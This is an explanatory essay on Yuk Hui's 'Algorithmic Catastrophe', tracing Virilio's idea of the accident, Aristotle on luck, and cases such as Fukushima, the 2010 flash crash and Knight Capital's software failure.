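# Yuk Hui's "Algorithmic Catastrophe: The Revenge of Contingency"

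## The essay and Virilio's idea of the accident

*Algorithmic Catastrophe: The Revenge of Contingency* (2015) is an essay by the philosopher Yuk Hui on chance, reason and the failures of automated systems. Hui studied computer engineering at the University of Hong Kong and took his doctorate in London under the French philosopher of technology Bernard Stiegler. He is now professor of philosophy at Erasmus University Rotterdam. The essay first appeared in issue 23 of *Parrhesia*, a journal of critical philosophy. Stiegler died in 2020, and *Parrhesia* (2020) reprinted the essay in issue 34, a memorial issue made up largely of his own texts.

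Hui writes about contingency, the condition of what could have been otherwise. He argues that people have long used reason to keep chance out of their affairs, and that over time they have moved their reasoning into tools, machines and algorithms. They now depend on the resulting order, which he calls second nature, and that order produces chance events of its own. The most extreme of these is the algorithmic catastrophe, a disaster that automated algorithms cause. One of Hui's examples is the "flash crash" of the financial market. The "revenge" in the title is the return of chance through the systems meant to control it.

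Hui starts from an older account of technology and disaster by the French theorist Paul Virilio, who took his vocabulary from Aristotle.

### Two senses of "accident"

In Aristotle's philosophy, a substance is a thing that exists in its own right, such as a particular horse or man. An accident is a property that a substance could lack and still be what it is. Hui's example is a red apple. The apple may be green before it ripens and brown when it rots, but it remains the same apple, so its redness is an accident. Being an apple is not an accident, because the apple could not lose that property and still exist.

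The Greek word for an accident in this sense, *symbebekos*, also covers chance events. Aristotle's example in the *Metaphysics* is a man who digs a hole for a plant and happens to find treasure. Aristotle used one word for both because neither connection, of red with apples or of treasure with digging, holds always or for the most part. He thought scientific knowledge deals only with what holds always or for the most part, so he concluded that there can be no science of accidents.

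Hui calls this double use a conflation. On his reading, Virilio thought the conflation was fully realized in the age of technological catastrophe, when the mishap that befalls a machine has become one of the machine's own properties.

### Virilio's original accident

Virilio (1932–2018) was an urbanist who ran an architecture school in Paris for thirty years. He spent much of the Second World War as a child in Nantes, under German occupation and then Allied bombing. "War was my university," he told the political theorist James Der Derian (1997) in an interview. Most of his books are about speed and what it does to cities, armies and perception. He was interested in the accident as the counterpart of speed, and came to call the disaster that arrives with an invention its "original accident".

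Virilio never set the argument out formally, but one can put it together from texts he wrote over some twenty years. It begins with the claim that an invention determines which kinds of accident can happen. In *Pure War*, his book of conversations with the critic Sylvère Lotringer, he says, "Every technology produces, provokes, programs a specific accident." Nobody could die in a derailment before there were rails. Whoever invented the ship invented the shipwreck, and the builders of the first motorways made it possible for three hundred cars to collide in five minutes.

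Virilio also argues that accidents reveal what a technology is, because users stop noticing a machine that works, and a wreck exposes its workings. He told Der Derian that he learned far more about technology from a ship that sinks than from one that floats. In his foreword to *Unknown Quantity* (2002), the catalogue of an exhibition on accidents, he attributes to Aristotle the principle that "the accident reveals the substance".

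Virilio concludes from these claims that the accident belongs to the thing. In *Pure War*, he says that philosophers had treated the substance as necessary and the accident as relative and contingent, but that this order is now reversing. He therefore argues that anyone who wants to go on living with technology must think of a substance as "both the object and its accident".

In 1986 a large new science museum opened at La Villette in Paris. In *The Museum of Accidents*, published that year, Virilio complained that such museums showed only successes. He wanted a museum of breakdowns, which would accustom engineers and the public to the unusual and break their habit of trusting machines. Against Aristotle, he argued that there is a science of accidents, now that simulators let engineers rehearse failures before they occur. A first version of the museum, the exhibition *Unknown Quantity*, ran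 at the Fondation Cartier in Paris from November 2002 to March 2003. It included a large installation by the architect Lebbeus Woods, a huge sculpture by Nancy Rubins, artists' films and archive television footage of disasters.

### Whether the argument trades on an ambiguity

Virilio's argument seems to equivocate between two senses of "accident", the capacity to fail and the failure itself. Ships are necessarily able to sink, because a ship floats by keeping water out of its hull and any hull can be breached. But the sinking of the *Titanic* in April 1912 was contingent, since on another course or at a lower speed it would have missed the iceberg. From "necessarily, every ship can sink" it does not follow that any ship ever will. So Virilio's claim that the accident is becoming necessary is true of the capacity to sink but false of the sinking. Yet his examples are all events (sinkings,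 derailments and crashes).

The line he credits to Aristotle, without giving a reference, has the same problem. Aristotle says something close in *On the Soul*, that knowing a thing's accidents helps a great deal towards knowing what the thing is. But by accidents Aristotle means properties, not mishaps.

Virilio also did not need to invert Aristotle. The *Metaphysics* allows for accidents that belong to a thing necessarily without being part of its definition. For instance, the angles of every triangle add up to two right angles, though a triangle is defined only as a figure with three sides. The capacity to sink fits this class quite well, since every ship has it but a shipwright can define a ship without mentioning it. Virilio's thesis therefore has a place in Aristotle's scheme, but without the inversion he announced.

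The best reply on Virilio's behalf uses a definition he borrowed from the poet Paul Valéry and quoted in the 2002 foreword. It defines an accident as the appearance of a quality that another of the thing's qualities had masked. Sugar in a bowl is already soluble, but its solubility appears only when it dissolves. Similarly, a wreck is a contingent event that reveals a necessary property. This definition connects the two senses of "accident" while keeping them distinct, so the argument no longer depends on a pun.

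The reply can also make sense of Virilio's 1986 description of the accident as "unusual and yet inevitable". According to a press report on his museum project, summarized by ArtsJournal in *The Accidents Waiting To Happen*, he held that only the timing and consequences of an accident are hard to predict. Suppose that each voyage carries an independent one in 10,000 risk of shipwreck. A wreck is then unusual on any one voyage, and a passenger can reasonably ignore the risk. But the chance of at least one wreck over *n* voyages is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ, which for 50,000 voyages is about 99.3 percent, so a wreck somewhere in a large fleet is close to inevitable.

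However, this inevitability depends on how people use and improve the technology, not on what a ship is. Imagine a machine with an expected 0.1 disasters in its first year, whose makers halve that figure every year afterwards. The expected total is then 0.2, and the odds are at least four to one that a disaster never happens. Shipping and road traffic have never been like that, but the example shows that the invention alone doesn't settle the matter, although Virilio's word "programs" suggests that it does. He may not have meant it so strictly. Patrick Crogan reads his work as a series of "tendential analyses", studies of where a technology is heading, and people can resist a tendency.

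Virilio's claim that accidents reveal the substance also needs narrowing. He wrote his 1986 essay within weeks of the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, and he gave two explanations for it. The first was that the shuttle's makers had joined such ill-matched technologies that, he thought, the real surprise was that it ever left the ground. The second was NASA's complacency and its absurdly low estimate of the risk. Only the first is about the substance. The presidential commission traced the explosion to a rubber seal in one of the boosters, which had stiffened in the cold, and to managers who launched despite engineers' warnings. A crash can reveal a problem with a kind of machine, with one joint, or with the office that approved the launch, and it takes an investigation to find out which.

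### The integral accident

The fleet calculation treats each voyage as independent, which is roughly right for ships, since one wreck seldom causes another. Virilio thought that information networks had ended this independence. He told Der Derian that older technologies had local accidents, whereas the accident of information technology is general or global. His example was program trading, the buying and selling of shares by computer. He was probably thinking of the Wall Street crash of October 1987, when many large investors used programs that sold as prices fell. Their sales pushed prices lower and set off more sales, so together the programs made the fall worse, even though each did what its designers wanted.

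He later called this the integral accident. In a second text titled *The Museum of Accidents*, written for the 2002 exhibition, Virilio describes it as an accident on a planetary scale that includes many other incidents and disasters "in a chain reaction". When John Armitage asked him about the war of 1999 in the interview *The Kosovo War Took Place In Orbital Space*, he compared it to what people at the stock exchange call systemic risk, the risk that one institution's failure brings down the others. The comparison is a good one because in linked systems one failure makes the next more likely. Engineers who multiply the small separate risks together will badly underestimate the chance that everything fails at once.

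Virilio's evidence for the integral accident is weaker. He told Armitage that automated trading programs had sparked the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s, but economists mostly blame fixed exchange rates and short-term debts in foreign currency. In the museum text he cites a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re in which man-made disasters accounted for 70 percent of damage. That study counts separate disasters costing more than 35 million dollars each, so it doesn't show whether one disaster sets off another. He also uses the term inconsistently. He contrasted the "specific" accident of the atomic bomb with the integral accident of information systems when speaking to Armitage, but in the museum text he makes Chernobyl, an accident at a single reactor, the emblem of the coming general catastrophe.

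Radical Philosophy's obituary, *Paul Virilio, 1932–2018*, explains that for Virilio catastrophes come from technical success, and the better an invention performs, the worse its accident. A faster train derails with more force, and a network that carries orders around the world instantly also carries errors just as quickly.

### Where Hui leaves Virilio

Hui keeps the double meaning of the accident and the idea that machines introduce new kinds of chance. He rejects Virilio's eschatological framing of global disasters. In the 2002 foreword, Virilio wrote that a "philosophy of postindustrial eschatology" still had to be developed, eschatology being the doctrine of the last things, including the end of the world. Hui objects that this picture of worldwide disaster overlooks the global technical system.

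The objection is unfair if taken literally, because Virilio was discussing program trading, systemic risk and the chain reaction well over a decade before Hui's essay, and all three involve systems that fail because they are connected. The charge of eschatology can also be overstated, since the obituary describes Virilio as a Catholic who was apocalyptic in the old sense of revealing something and who did not warn of a final catastrophe.

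Still, Hui has a point that Virilio's explanation is incomplete. Virilio says that linked systems fail together because of speed, and then he mostly turns to analogy. He liked to say that interactivity is to real space what radioactivity is to the atmosphere. He does not describe how the systems fit together, or explain why people who wanted to eliminate chance built something so exposed to it. He partly admitted this to Der Derian when he said that the stock market crash was the only model anyone had for the new kind of accident, and that it was not sufficient.

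Hui therefore moves the inquiry from the accident to contingency. The essay separates the contingency of second nature, which he illustrates with the Fukushima disaster of 2011, from the contingency of the laws of nature. The French philosopher Émile Boutroux argued in the nineteenth century that those laws are not necessary. A shipwreck does not need this distinction, because the sea and the hull account for it, but a failure among algorithms is harder to classify because every step follows a rule that somebody wrote. In a talk titled *On Algorithmic Catastrophe*, Hui reduced the problem to what an algorithm is and how one can conceive of contingency in it.

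## How technical systems make room for chance

Virilio did not explain how the effort to eliminate chance ended up producing more of it, so Hui turns to the history of reason for an explanation. He begins with Plato's *Protagoras*, a dialogue in which Socrates and the sophist Protagoras argue about whether anyone can teach virtue.

### From Plato's art of measurement to cybernetics

Protagoras tells a story about how humans got their skills. The gods told the Titan Epimetheus to share out powers among the animals, and he gave away fur, claws, wings and speed until he had nothing left for humans. His brother Prometheus found them naked and unarmed, so he stole fire and technical skill from the gods for them.

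Later in the dialogue, Socrates proposes another skill, an art of measurement. He says people choose badly because nearby pleasures look larger than distant ones, just as nearby objects do. Someone who could measure pleasures and pains at their true size would not make this mistake, and Socrates thinks such an art would save our lives.

Hui reads the dialogue through the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum's *The Fragility of Goodness* (1986). Greek tragedies are full of good people ruined by bad luck. Nussbaum calls Plato's dialogues an anti-tragic theater, because Plato wanted a good life to depend on reason and not on luck (*tuché*). Measurement would achieve this by treating all goods as quantities of the same thing. A person who lost one good could make up the loss with an equal amount of another, and someone torn between two duties would only have to work out which weighed more. Nussbaum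 thought something would be lost, because a parent who regards a child as a quantity of good, replaceable by the same quantity of something else, no longer loves the child as parents usually do. Hui later took up the value of contingency in *Sketch of an Axiology of Contingency* (2023).

Another difficulty with the plan is that a remedy for bad luck can cause accidents of its own. Fire protects people from cold and hunger, two of the oldest kinds of bad luck, but it can also burn down their houses, just as the ship in Virilio's example makes shipwrecks possible.

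Stiegler, Hui's teacher, built a theory of technology on the same myth. In *The Fault of Epimetheus* (1994) he argued that humans have no fixed nature and, as in the myth, no power of their own. They became human by making up for this lack with things outside their bodies. He took the word "exteriorization" from the anthropologist André Leroi-Gourhan, who used it for the transfer of bodily and mental functions into objects. A stone blade does the work of teeth, and writing does some of the work of memory. Hui applies the idea to reasoning. In the abstract of *Algorithmic Catastrophe* he attributes second nature to "the constant exteriorization of reason in its effort to overcome contingency". Stiegler's theory also helps explain why people can't simply give up the resulting systems, since in his view no complete human being ever existed without them.

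The last stage of this history is Martin Heidegger's view of cybernetics. When the magazine *Der Spiegel* asked him in 1966 what would take the place of philosophy, he answered "Cybernetics," the name Norbert Wiener had given in 1948 to the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Heidegger thought that metaphysics, since Plato, had looked for the ground of everything that exists, and that this search had gradually turned the world into something to calculate and control. He believed that cybernetics completed metaphysics and left philosophy with nothing further to do, because it describes organisms, machines and societies in the same terms, as processes steered by information. Hui later devoted a book to this claim, *Recursivity and Contingency* (2019). In the acknowledgements, he says that he wants to examine the claim critically and find ways beyond the present technical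 paradigm.

A history that runs from Plato to the computer through three modern interpreters is inevitably selective. Many engineers have built dams and fuses without trying to complete metaphysics. Cybernetics also continues Plato's project less closely than Heidegger's claim suggests. Socrates wanted to measure everything correctly beforehand, whereas a thermostat uses feedback to correct the temperature after somebody opens a window, without predicting when that will happen. Cybernetics therefore assumes that disturbances will occur, and Aristotle had already given up on eliminating them.

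### Luck and spontaneity in Aristotle

In Plato's *Euthydemus*, Socrates gets his companion to agree that wise pilots, generals and doctors need no good luck on top of their wisdom. Aristotle, the first philosopher to give a systematic account of luck, disagreed. Johnson explains in *Luck in Aristotle's Physics and Ethics* that Aristotle tried to reduce the role of luck in a good life but concluded that some luck could not be eliminated.

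Aristotle's account of luck in the *Physics* begins with events that happen neither always nor for the most part, and picks out those whose results somebody might have aimed at. His example is a man collecting money for a feast who goes somewhere on other business and happens to meet a contributor, who pays him. Had he known the contributor was there, he would have gone to collect the money. His errand caused him to get the money, but only incidentally, in the way that a flute player can be the cause of a house if the builder happens to play the flute. He might equally have gone there for many other reasons, such as following somebody, avoiding somebody or seeing a show. The possible causes have no limit, and Aristotle thinks this is why people suppose that luck is beyond human understanding.

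Democritus held that luck does not exist, because every event has a definite cause. According to a later commentator whom Johnson cites, Democritus would have said that a man who dug up treasure found it because he wanted to plant an olive tree. Aristotle can accept that this is why the man dug, but the intention explains the digging much better than it explains finding the treasure.

Aristotle's other word for chance is *automaton*, or spontaneity. A horse walks out of danger and survives, although it did not move for the sake of safety. A tripod falls and lands on its feet, so that someone can sit on it. In both cases an external cause produces a result that could have been somebody's purpose but was not. For Aristotle, such an event is also luck only if it falls within the sphere of deliberate choice and involves an agent capable of choosing. Horses, tripods and small children cannot choose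 in this way, so they cannot do anything by luck. Luck, as in the case of the man with the money, is therefore one kind of spontaneity.

Hui reads the distinction differently, holding that thought can determine the automaton (spontaneity) but not tuché (luck). This does not follow from Aristotle's text and is hard to reconcile with it. If every lucky event is also spontaneous, anyone who could determine all spontaneous events could also determine the lucky ones. Hui could narrow the claim to events that are spontaneous but not lucky, such as the horse's escape. But Aristotle says that both kinds of chance have an infinite number of possible causes, and he never suggests that those of the horse's escape are easier to determine. If anything, he puts luck closer to thought, since only beings that deliberate can have it.

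The claim makes more sense if "automaton" means a machine. Aristotle sometimes used the word that way. In *Generation of Animals* he compares a developing embryo to automatic puppets, in which one movement sets off the next. An engineer can determine what such a puppet will do because it does the same thing every time. But in the *Physics*, something that happens every time is not due to chance. Hui has moved from one meaning of the word to another, and he can't claim Aristotle's authority for the result.

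His conclusion still holds after the correction. In the abstract he writes that today "the automaton as automation is creating a new form of tuché". Aristotle could agree, provided that the luck belongs to people, since a server cannot be unlucky. Suppose a woman moves the only copy of her photographs to a data centre to keep them safe, and the building burns down that night. She acted for a purpose, the outcome bore directly on that purpose, and storing photographs does not usually lead to a fire. This is bad luck in Aristotle's sense, and she could not have had it before there were data centres.

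### What a law leaves out and what a designer puts in

Hui also separates this kind of chance from the contingency of nature. For the latter he uses Boutroux, who argued in his 1874 thesis *The Contingency of the Laws of Nature* that a law always rests on something outside it. An example is the gas law PV = C, where P is the pressure of a gas, V is its volume and C is a constant. Squeezing a litre of gas at one atmosphere into half a litre doubles the pressure to two atmospheres, so the product stays the same. The equation does not explain the value of C, and it holds only for a fixed amount of gas at a fixed temperature. If the gas warms from 300 to 330 kelvin, C rises by a tenth.

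Physicists can include temperature in a wider law, PV = NkT, where N is the number of molecules and T is the temperature. But this law has its own unexplained constant of nature, k, and it assumes that molecules take up no space and do not attract one another. Real gases depart from it at high pressure. Boutroux compared laws to the bed of a torrent, which the water follows but has also cut for itself.

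The gas law shows that one regularity depends on another. It does not show that the whole order of nature could have been otherwise, because the conditions outside a law might themselves be necessary. Boutroux thought they were not, because he believed that no one could derive life from matter, or consciousness from life. A reductionist can reply that physicists did derive the gas law, PV = C, from the motion of molecules, and will expect similar derivations for life and consciousness.

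Hui does not need to settle that dispute, because he wants a contrast with technical systems. Nobody chose the value of C, but the designer of a machine has decided which conditions matter, how far they may vary and what should happen when they vary too much. An electrician who fits a fuse doesn't know when the current will surge, but has provided for a surge. This is relative contingency, a disturbance that surprises people but is of a kind the designer has allowed for. It resembles Louis Pasteur's idea that chance favours the prepared mind. In his foreword to Hui's book, the philosopher Howard Caygill says that the contingency Hui has in mind there is different, because nobody can prepare for it. That leaves the question of whether preparing for the first kind of contingency helps to bring about the second.

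### Fukushima

Hui uses "second nature" to mean a structure in which natural and technical parts depend on one another as organs do. Cicero had long before written that people use their hands to make a kind of second nature within nature, thinking of things like farms and canals. In *Recursivity and Contingency*, Hui writes that "the relation between technics and contingency must be analyzed materially", a line that Díaz Alva quotes in *Technics and Contingency* (2024). In Hui's main illustration of second nature, the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, the relevant material was mostly electrical equipment.

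When the earthquake struck on 11 March 2011, the reactors running at Fukushima shut down automatically. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, so the plant still needed electricity for its cooling pumps. But the earthquake had also knocked down a small transmission tower and cut off the outside supply, as e-flux's *The Entropic Silence of Fukushima* recounts. The back-up generators started as designed. Less than an hour later, the tsunami came over the sea wall and swamped most of them, and three reactors melted down over the following days.

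Hui says that the tsunami was only part of the cause of the Fukushima meltdown. The same wave would have caused no meltdown on an empty coast or at a plant with working generators on higher ground. The nuclear plant at Onagawa was closer to the epicentre and met a wave of about the same height, but it stood higher above the sea, kept one outside power line and shut down safely.

The planners at Fukushima built a wall against tsunamis and installed generators in case of power cuts, but they did not adequately provide for a wave that could get over the wall and also disable the generators. An independent commission blamed human error and a failure of imagination, which e-flux calls "a lack of contingency for contingency". This account supports Hui's claim that the disaster came from the combined system. It gives less support to the idea that no one could have foreseen the disaster, because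 the plant's operator had itself estimated in 2008 that a tsunami could exceed 15 metres, and had not acted on the estimate in time.

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul drew a similar general lesson from nuclear accidents before Hui did. Garcia and Mateus Jerónimo (2013) recall in *Fukushima* that he wrote about Three Mile Island and Chernobyl in 1988. Ellul thought that modern societies had tried to control chance through calculation, and that the growing number and power of their technical means had made unpredictability endemic. Hui adds that engineers respond by building the expectation of failure into the system.

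### Designing for failure

Amazon rents out computing power from its data centres, and its engineers work on the principle that everything fails, which leads to the rule "design for failure". A customer who follows this rule keeps several copies of a program and its data on separate machines, preferably in separate buildings. Software constantly checks whether each machine is responding and, if one is not, sends its work to another.

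At Amazon's scale this is the only sensible approach. If a company has 100,000 hard disks and two percent of them fail each year, it loses 2,000 disks a year, or five or six a day. The company therefore expects disks to fail, although nobody can tell which one will be next. In Aristotle's terms, the failure is still an accident for the particular disk, but for the company it has become something that happens for the most part.

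An invented example, which is not Hui's, shows what can go wrong with such a design. Suppose that a service runs on three servers and works as long as at least one of them does. On any given day each server has a 1 percent chance of failing, independently of the others. The chance that all three fail on the same day is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. Now suppose that all three run the same software, and that on any given day there is a 0.1 percent chance that a fault in it stops them all at once. The chance of losing the whole service becomes

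0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.001001,

which is about a thousand times higher than before. A fourth server would hardly help, because it would run the same software. The fault is also easy to miss. Someone who watched a single server would see it fail on about 1.1 percent of days instead of 1 percent.

An engineer could fairly reply that the design was just incomplete. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure, and nuclear risk assessors have included such failures in their calculations since the 1970s. The flooded generators at Fukushima are a classic example. Once the designer knows about the problem, the obvious remedy is to run different software on each server.

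The remedy works less well than one would hope, because people who work separately can still build the same weakness into a system. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of the same program. The researchers ran every version on a million test inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent, partly because different programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult cases.

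But these numbers are also evidence against the word "revenge". With the software fault, all three servers fail on about 0.1 percent of days, while one server with the same fault would fail on 1.1 percent, so the extra machines still make the service about eleven times more reliable. The error is in the one-in-a-million estimate. A hospital that trusted that figure might throw away its paper records and then rely on a system a thousand times more likely to fail than it thought. Hui's argument is most convincing about this sort of dependence. It would be much weaker as a claim that safeguards generally leave people worse off.

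A safeguard can also create failures. For reliability, Amazon ran three copies of a program that kept the internet addresses of one of its databases up to date. In October 2025, according to the company's account, one copy fell behind and replaced a new set of addresses with an old one, just as another copy was deleting old sets. This left the database in Amazon's Virginia region with no address, and many services that depended on it stopped working. Unlike the shared fault in the server example, which would have been there with one machine or three, this collision between copies could not have happened without the redundancy. It is the best evidence for Hui's view that preparing for one kind of chance can produce another, although it doesn't show that such surprises will never run out. Amazon turned the program off worldwide and said it would fix the collision before turning it back on,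 which would make this failure, too, one that the designers had allowed for.

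## What Hui means by an algorithmic catastrophe

Hui uses the term "algorithmic catastrophe" for any catastrophe that automated algorithms produce. An algorithm is a finite list of steps that a machine can follow without using judgment, such as a rule for selling shares when their price falls. Hui sees these catastrophes as failures of reason, in contrast to material failures such as metal fatigue, in which repeated stress cracks a part until it breaks.

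Hui argues that an algorithm is reasoning carried out by a machine, and that it can go wrong even when every part of the machine works. He adds that algorithms run too fast for anyone to intervene, and that as programs multiply and interact, people find it harder to work out why something happened. He concludes that people are losing control of the systems they built to control chance.

### Failure without a broken part

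Algorithms can fail in working machines. The European rocket Ariane 5 destroyed itself about forty seconds into its first flight, in June 1996, because of a software error. Its guidance software stored a value related to horizontal velocity in a format that could not hold anything above 32,767. Engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, whose flight path kept the value below that limit. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, so the value exceeded the limit. The backup computer ran the same software and failed in the same way.

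The contrast with metal is less clear than Hui suggests. In 1954 two Comet airliners broke up in the air after fatigue cracks spread from openings in their cabins. The metal behaved as metal does under that much stress, but the designers had underestimated the stress, so the disasters were failures of reasoning too.

The Ariane case also complicates the idea that an algorithm is reason at work outside the mind. The engineers had reasoned correctly about Ariane 4, but the software that contained their conclusion could not check whether it still applied. This arguably supports Hui's argument, because reasoning built into a machine stays the same when circumstances change, unless someone thinks to revise it.

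### Incomputability and the Fibonacci program

To explain how a process that follows rules at every step can be contingent, Hui appeals to incomputability, particularly the work of the mathematician Gregory Chaitin.

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every possible program, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose someone had written such a checker. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, looping forever if the prediction is "stops" and stopping if it is "loops". The checker would be wrong about that program, so no such checker can exist.

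Chaitin built on this result in the 1970s. He imagined choosing a program by tossing a coin for each of its bits, and defined Ω as the probability that the program will stop:

Ω = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where the sum covers every program *p* that stops, and |p| is the length of *p* in bits. A three-bit program that stops contributes 1/8, for example. (No valid program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the total below 1.) Ω is a perfectly definite number, but no program can print all its digits, and any consistent set of axioms that a computer can list settles only finitely many of them.

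This limits what algorithms can do, but it does not make them contingent. Once a mathematician has fixed the programming language, no digit of Ω could have been different, so Ω is both incomputable and necessary. Turing's theorem shows that no single method can decide for every program whether it stops, but engineers can still prove that particular programs stop.

Some philosophers draw stronger conclusions from incomputability. Díaz Alva compares M. Beatrice Fazi and Mark Hansen, who both draw on Alfred North Whitehead's view that reality consists of processes, and combines their ideas into an account of a contingency that belongs to computation itself. In such an account, "contingent" has to mean something like "not fully captured by any finite set of rules". That idea may be useful, but it differs from the ordinary meaning of "contingent", which is that something could have been otherwise.

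Hui's example of an algorithm is a short recursive program, meaning one that calls itself, that computes Fibonacci numbers. Each Fibonacci number is the sum of the two before it: 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on. To find the 5th number (counting the first 0 as number 0), the program calls itself to find the 4th and the 3rd, and those calls make further calls until they reach number 0 or number 1. Hui later told the media theorist Geert Lovink, in *On Recursivity and Contingency* (2019), that recursion had fascinated him since he was a student because a few lines of code can solve a complicated problem.

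Those few lines can also create a great deal of work. If C(n) is the number of calls needed for the *n*th number, then

C(n) = 1 + C(n − 1) + C(n − 2), with C(0) = C(1) = 1.

Computing the 5th number takes 15 calls, and computing the 40th takes 331,160,281. A person following one call per second would need more than ten years to finish the 40th.

But anyone with a pencil can work out the answer, 102,334,155, in a few minutes by starting from 0 and 1 and doing 39 additions. The program takes so long because it keeps recomputing numbers it has already found. A process can thus be far too long to follow even when its result is easy to predict.

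For other processes, nobody knows a shortcut, so the only way to learn the result is to run the program. Such a process is unpredictable in practice, but it still gives the same result whenever it starts from the same state with the same inputs. The result is contingent because somebody could have written a different program, and the inputs could have been different or arrived in a different order. In a market, those inputs include orders from thousands of people and machines, so Hui can attribute contingency to what people connect to the algorithm, without relying on incomputability.

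### Acceleration, delay and immanence

Hui describes the algorithmic catastrophe along three temporal dimensions: acceleration, delay and immanence. Acceleration is the increasing speed of automated operations, and delay is the time people lose before they can respond. Immanence is less clear, but it presumably means that the catastrophe already exists as a possibility inside the working system and does not have to come from outside the way the tsunami did at Fukushima.

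Norbert Wiener had described the delay in 1960, in an article in *Science* on the moral and technical consequences of automation. He compared the people in charge of a fast machine to a driver who sees a wall but hits it before he can stop the car. He also described a slower delay, in which people can understand everything a machine does but take so much longer to understand it than the machine takes to act that their criticism comes too late to matter. In the abstract of his talk, Hui quotes another of Wiener's warnings from the 1960s, that the penalty for errors of foresight "will be enormously increased" once automation comes into full use.

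The computer scientist Arthur Samuel, who wrote a famous draughts-playing program, replied to Wiener in *Science* the same year. He argued that a machine has no will and that only what people put into it can come out. This does not really answer Wiener, who feared that people would put in the wrong thing and find out too late.

The abstract of *Algorithmic Catastrophe* pairs Wiener's warning with a more recent one by the physicist Stephen Hawking. In a 2014 newspaper article, Hawking and three other scientists wrote that the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it, and the long-term impact on whether anyone can control it. They were thinking of machines that might become more intelligent than people. Wiener's point about time requires only that machines be faster than people, so it is more relevant to the trading programs in use when Hui wrote.

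People can be too slow to intervene in a process without losing control of it, however. A fuse melts too fast for anyone to step in, but nobody needs to, because the electrician made the decision beforehand. People lose control when a fast process does something nobody has prepared for. Hui therefore has to show that this happens, and most of his evidence comes from finance.

### Three market crashes

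In the talk, Hui calls flash crashes the most obvious examples of algorithmic catastrophe. He connects them with the French philosopher Jean-Luc Nancy's hint, in a book about Fukushima, that the world has entered an epoch of catastrophe.

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several percent within minutes and soon recovered most of the loss. Hui gives 4.1 billion dollars as the amount lost, but this was the value of one sell order. Chilton (2010), a member of one of the two regulatory bodies that investigated, explained in his statement *Crash Cart* that an institutional firm had used a program to sell 75,000 contracts valued at over 4 billion dollars. These were E-Mini futures, which are bets on the S&P 500 share index, each worth 50 dollars times the index. With the index near 1,100, the order was worth 75,000 × 50 × 1,100, or about 4.1 billion dollars.

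According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the firm's program set its orders at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell in fractions of a second, at first bought many of the contracts, then started selling them quickly, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold more, as CNNMoney (2010) reported. For instance, if trading rose from 10,000 to 40,000 contracts a minute, the program would increase its sales from 900 to 3,600 a minute, even if no new buyer had appeared.

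CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where E-Minis trade, disputed the emphasis on this order. It described the sale as genuine hedging, meant to protect the firm's other investments, and said it made up only 1.3 percent of the day's 5.7 million E-Mini contracts. CME had an interest in defending its market, and a share of the whole day's trading is weak evidence of the effect of selling so much in about twenty minutes. Its statement that its automatic safeguards had all "operated as designed" supports Hui's argument, since prices collapsed although nothing in the exchange's machinery had broken.

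The safeguards are also evidence against Hui's view, because they show that control had not disappeared in 2010. At 2.45 p.m. one of them stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. No person could have judged the situation that quickly, but people had written the rule in advance. Regulators then introduced similar pauses for individual shares. But extending the safeguards also caused trouble. On 24 August 2015 the new pauses halted trading nearly 1,300 times, which made some funds harder to price and probably added to the confusion.

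Hui's second case, a crash in Singapore in October 2013 that he says lost 6.9 billion dollars, turned out to be the result of price manipulation rather than an algorithmic catastrophe. The shares of three companies, Blumont, Asiasons and LionGold, had risen for months before they collapsed. In *Soh Chee Wen v Public Prosecutor and another appeal* (2026), the Singapore Court of Appeal held John Soh Chee Wen and Quah Su-Ling responsible. They had pushed up the prices through 189 trading accounts in the names of 60 people and companies. When they could no longer do so, the shares fell sharply on 4 and 7 October, and the companies lost about 7.8 billion Singapore dollars in market value, or roughly 6.2 billion US dollars at the time.

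The court upheld sentences of 36 years for Soh and 20 for Quah. Singapore Police Force's *Convictions And Sentences Upheld For Masterminds Behind Singapore's Largest Stock Market Manipulation* (2026) describes the case as the largest of its kind in the country's history. Prosecutors did not charge the pair until 2016, so Hui could not have known the verdict when he wrote. But the judges attributed the crash to fourteen months of fraud, so it is no longer good evidence about algorithms. The American crash also involved manipulation. Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, later admitted using a program that day to place large orders he meant to cancel, though economists disagree about how much this contributed to the crash.

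The collapse of the trading firm Knight Capital is Hui's best example. Min, in *Systemic failures and organizational risk*, treats it as a notable example of the new kinds of failure introduced by algorithmic trading. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described what happened in an October 2013 order. When Knight installed new software on its eight servers, a technician missed one. The new software reused a signal that had once activated an old function, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. On the morning of 1 August 2012, the signal activated the old function on the eighth server. The function kept sending orders that the market had already filled, because in 2005 a programmer had moved the code that kept count. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders became more than four million trades, and Knight lost over 460 million dollars.

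All three of Hui's dimensions apply here. The trades went out far faster than anyone could check them, and the dangerous code had been in a working system for years. The delay was of Wiener's slower kind. Forty-five minutes was long enough to press a button, but Knight's staff did not know what was wrong. They guessed that the new software was to blame and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated the old function on those servers too.

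### Whether industrial accidents are different

Hui claims that people can trace an industrial accident to its cause and avoid it the next time, but that this is harder with algorithmic catastrophes. The Comet fits his claim about industrial accidents. Investigators put a whole fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure until the fuselage split. The manufacturer then redesigned the aircraft.

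The American sociologist Charles Perrow had given strong reasons against the contrast in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He asked whether the parts of systems such as nuclear and chemical plants could interact in ways that nobody expected, and how tightly the parts were coupled, meaning how quickly trouble in one would spread to the next. Perrow thought that when parts interact unpredictably and are tightly coupled, small failures will sooner or later combine into an accident that the operators cannot understand in time. He called such accidents normal, however rare they are, because they follow from the way the system is built.

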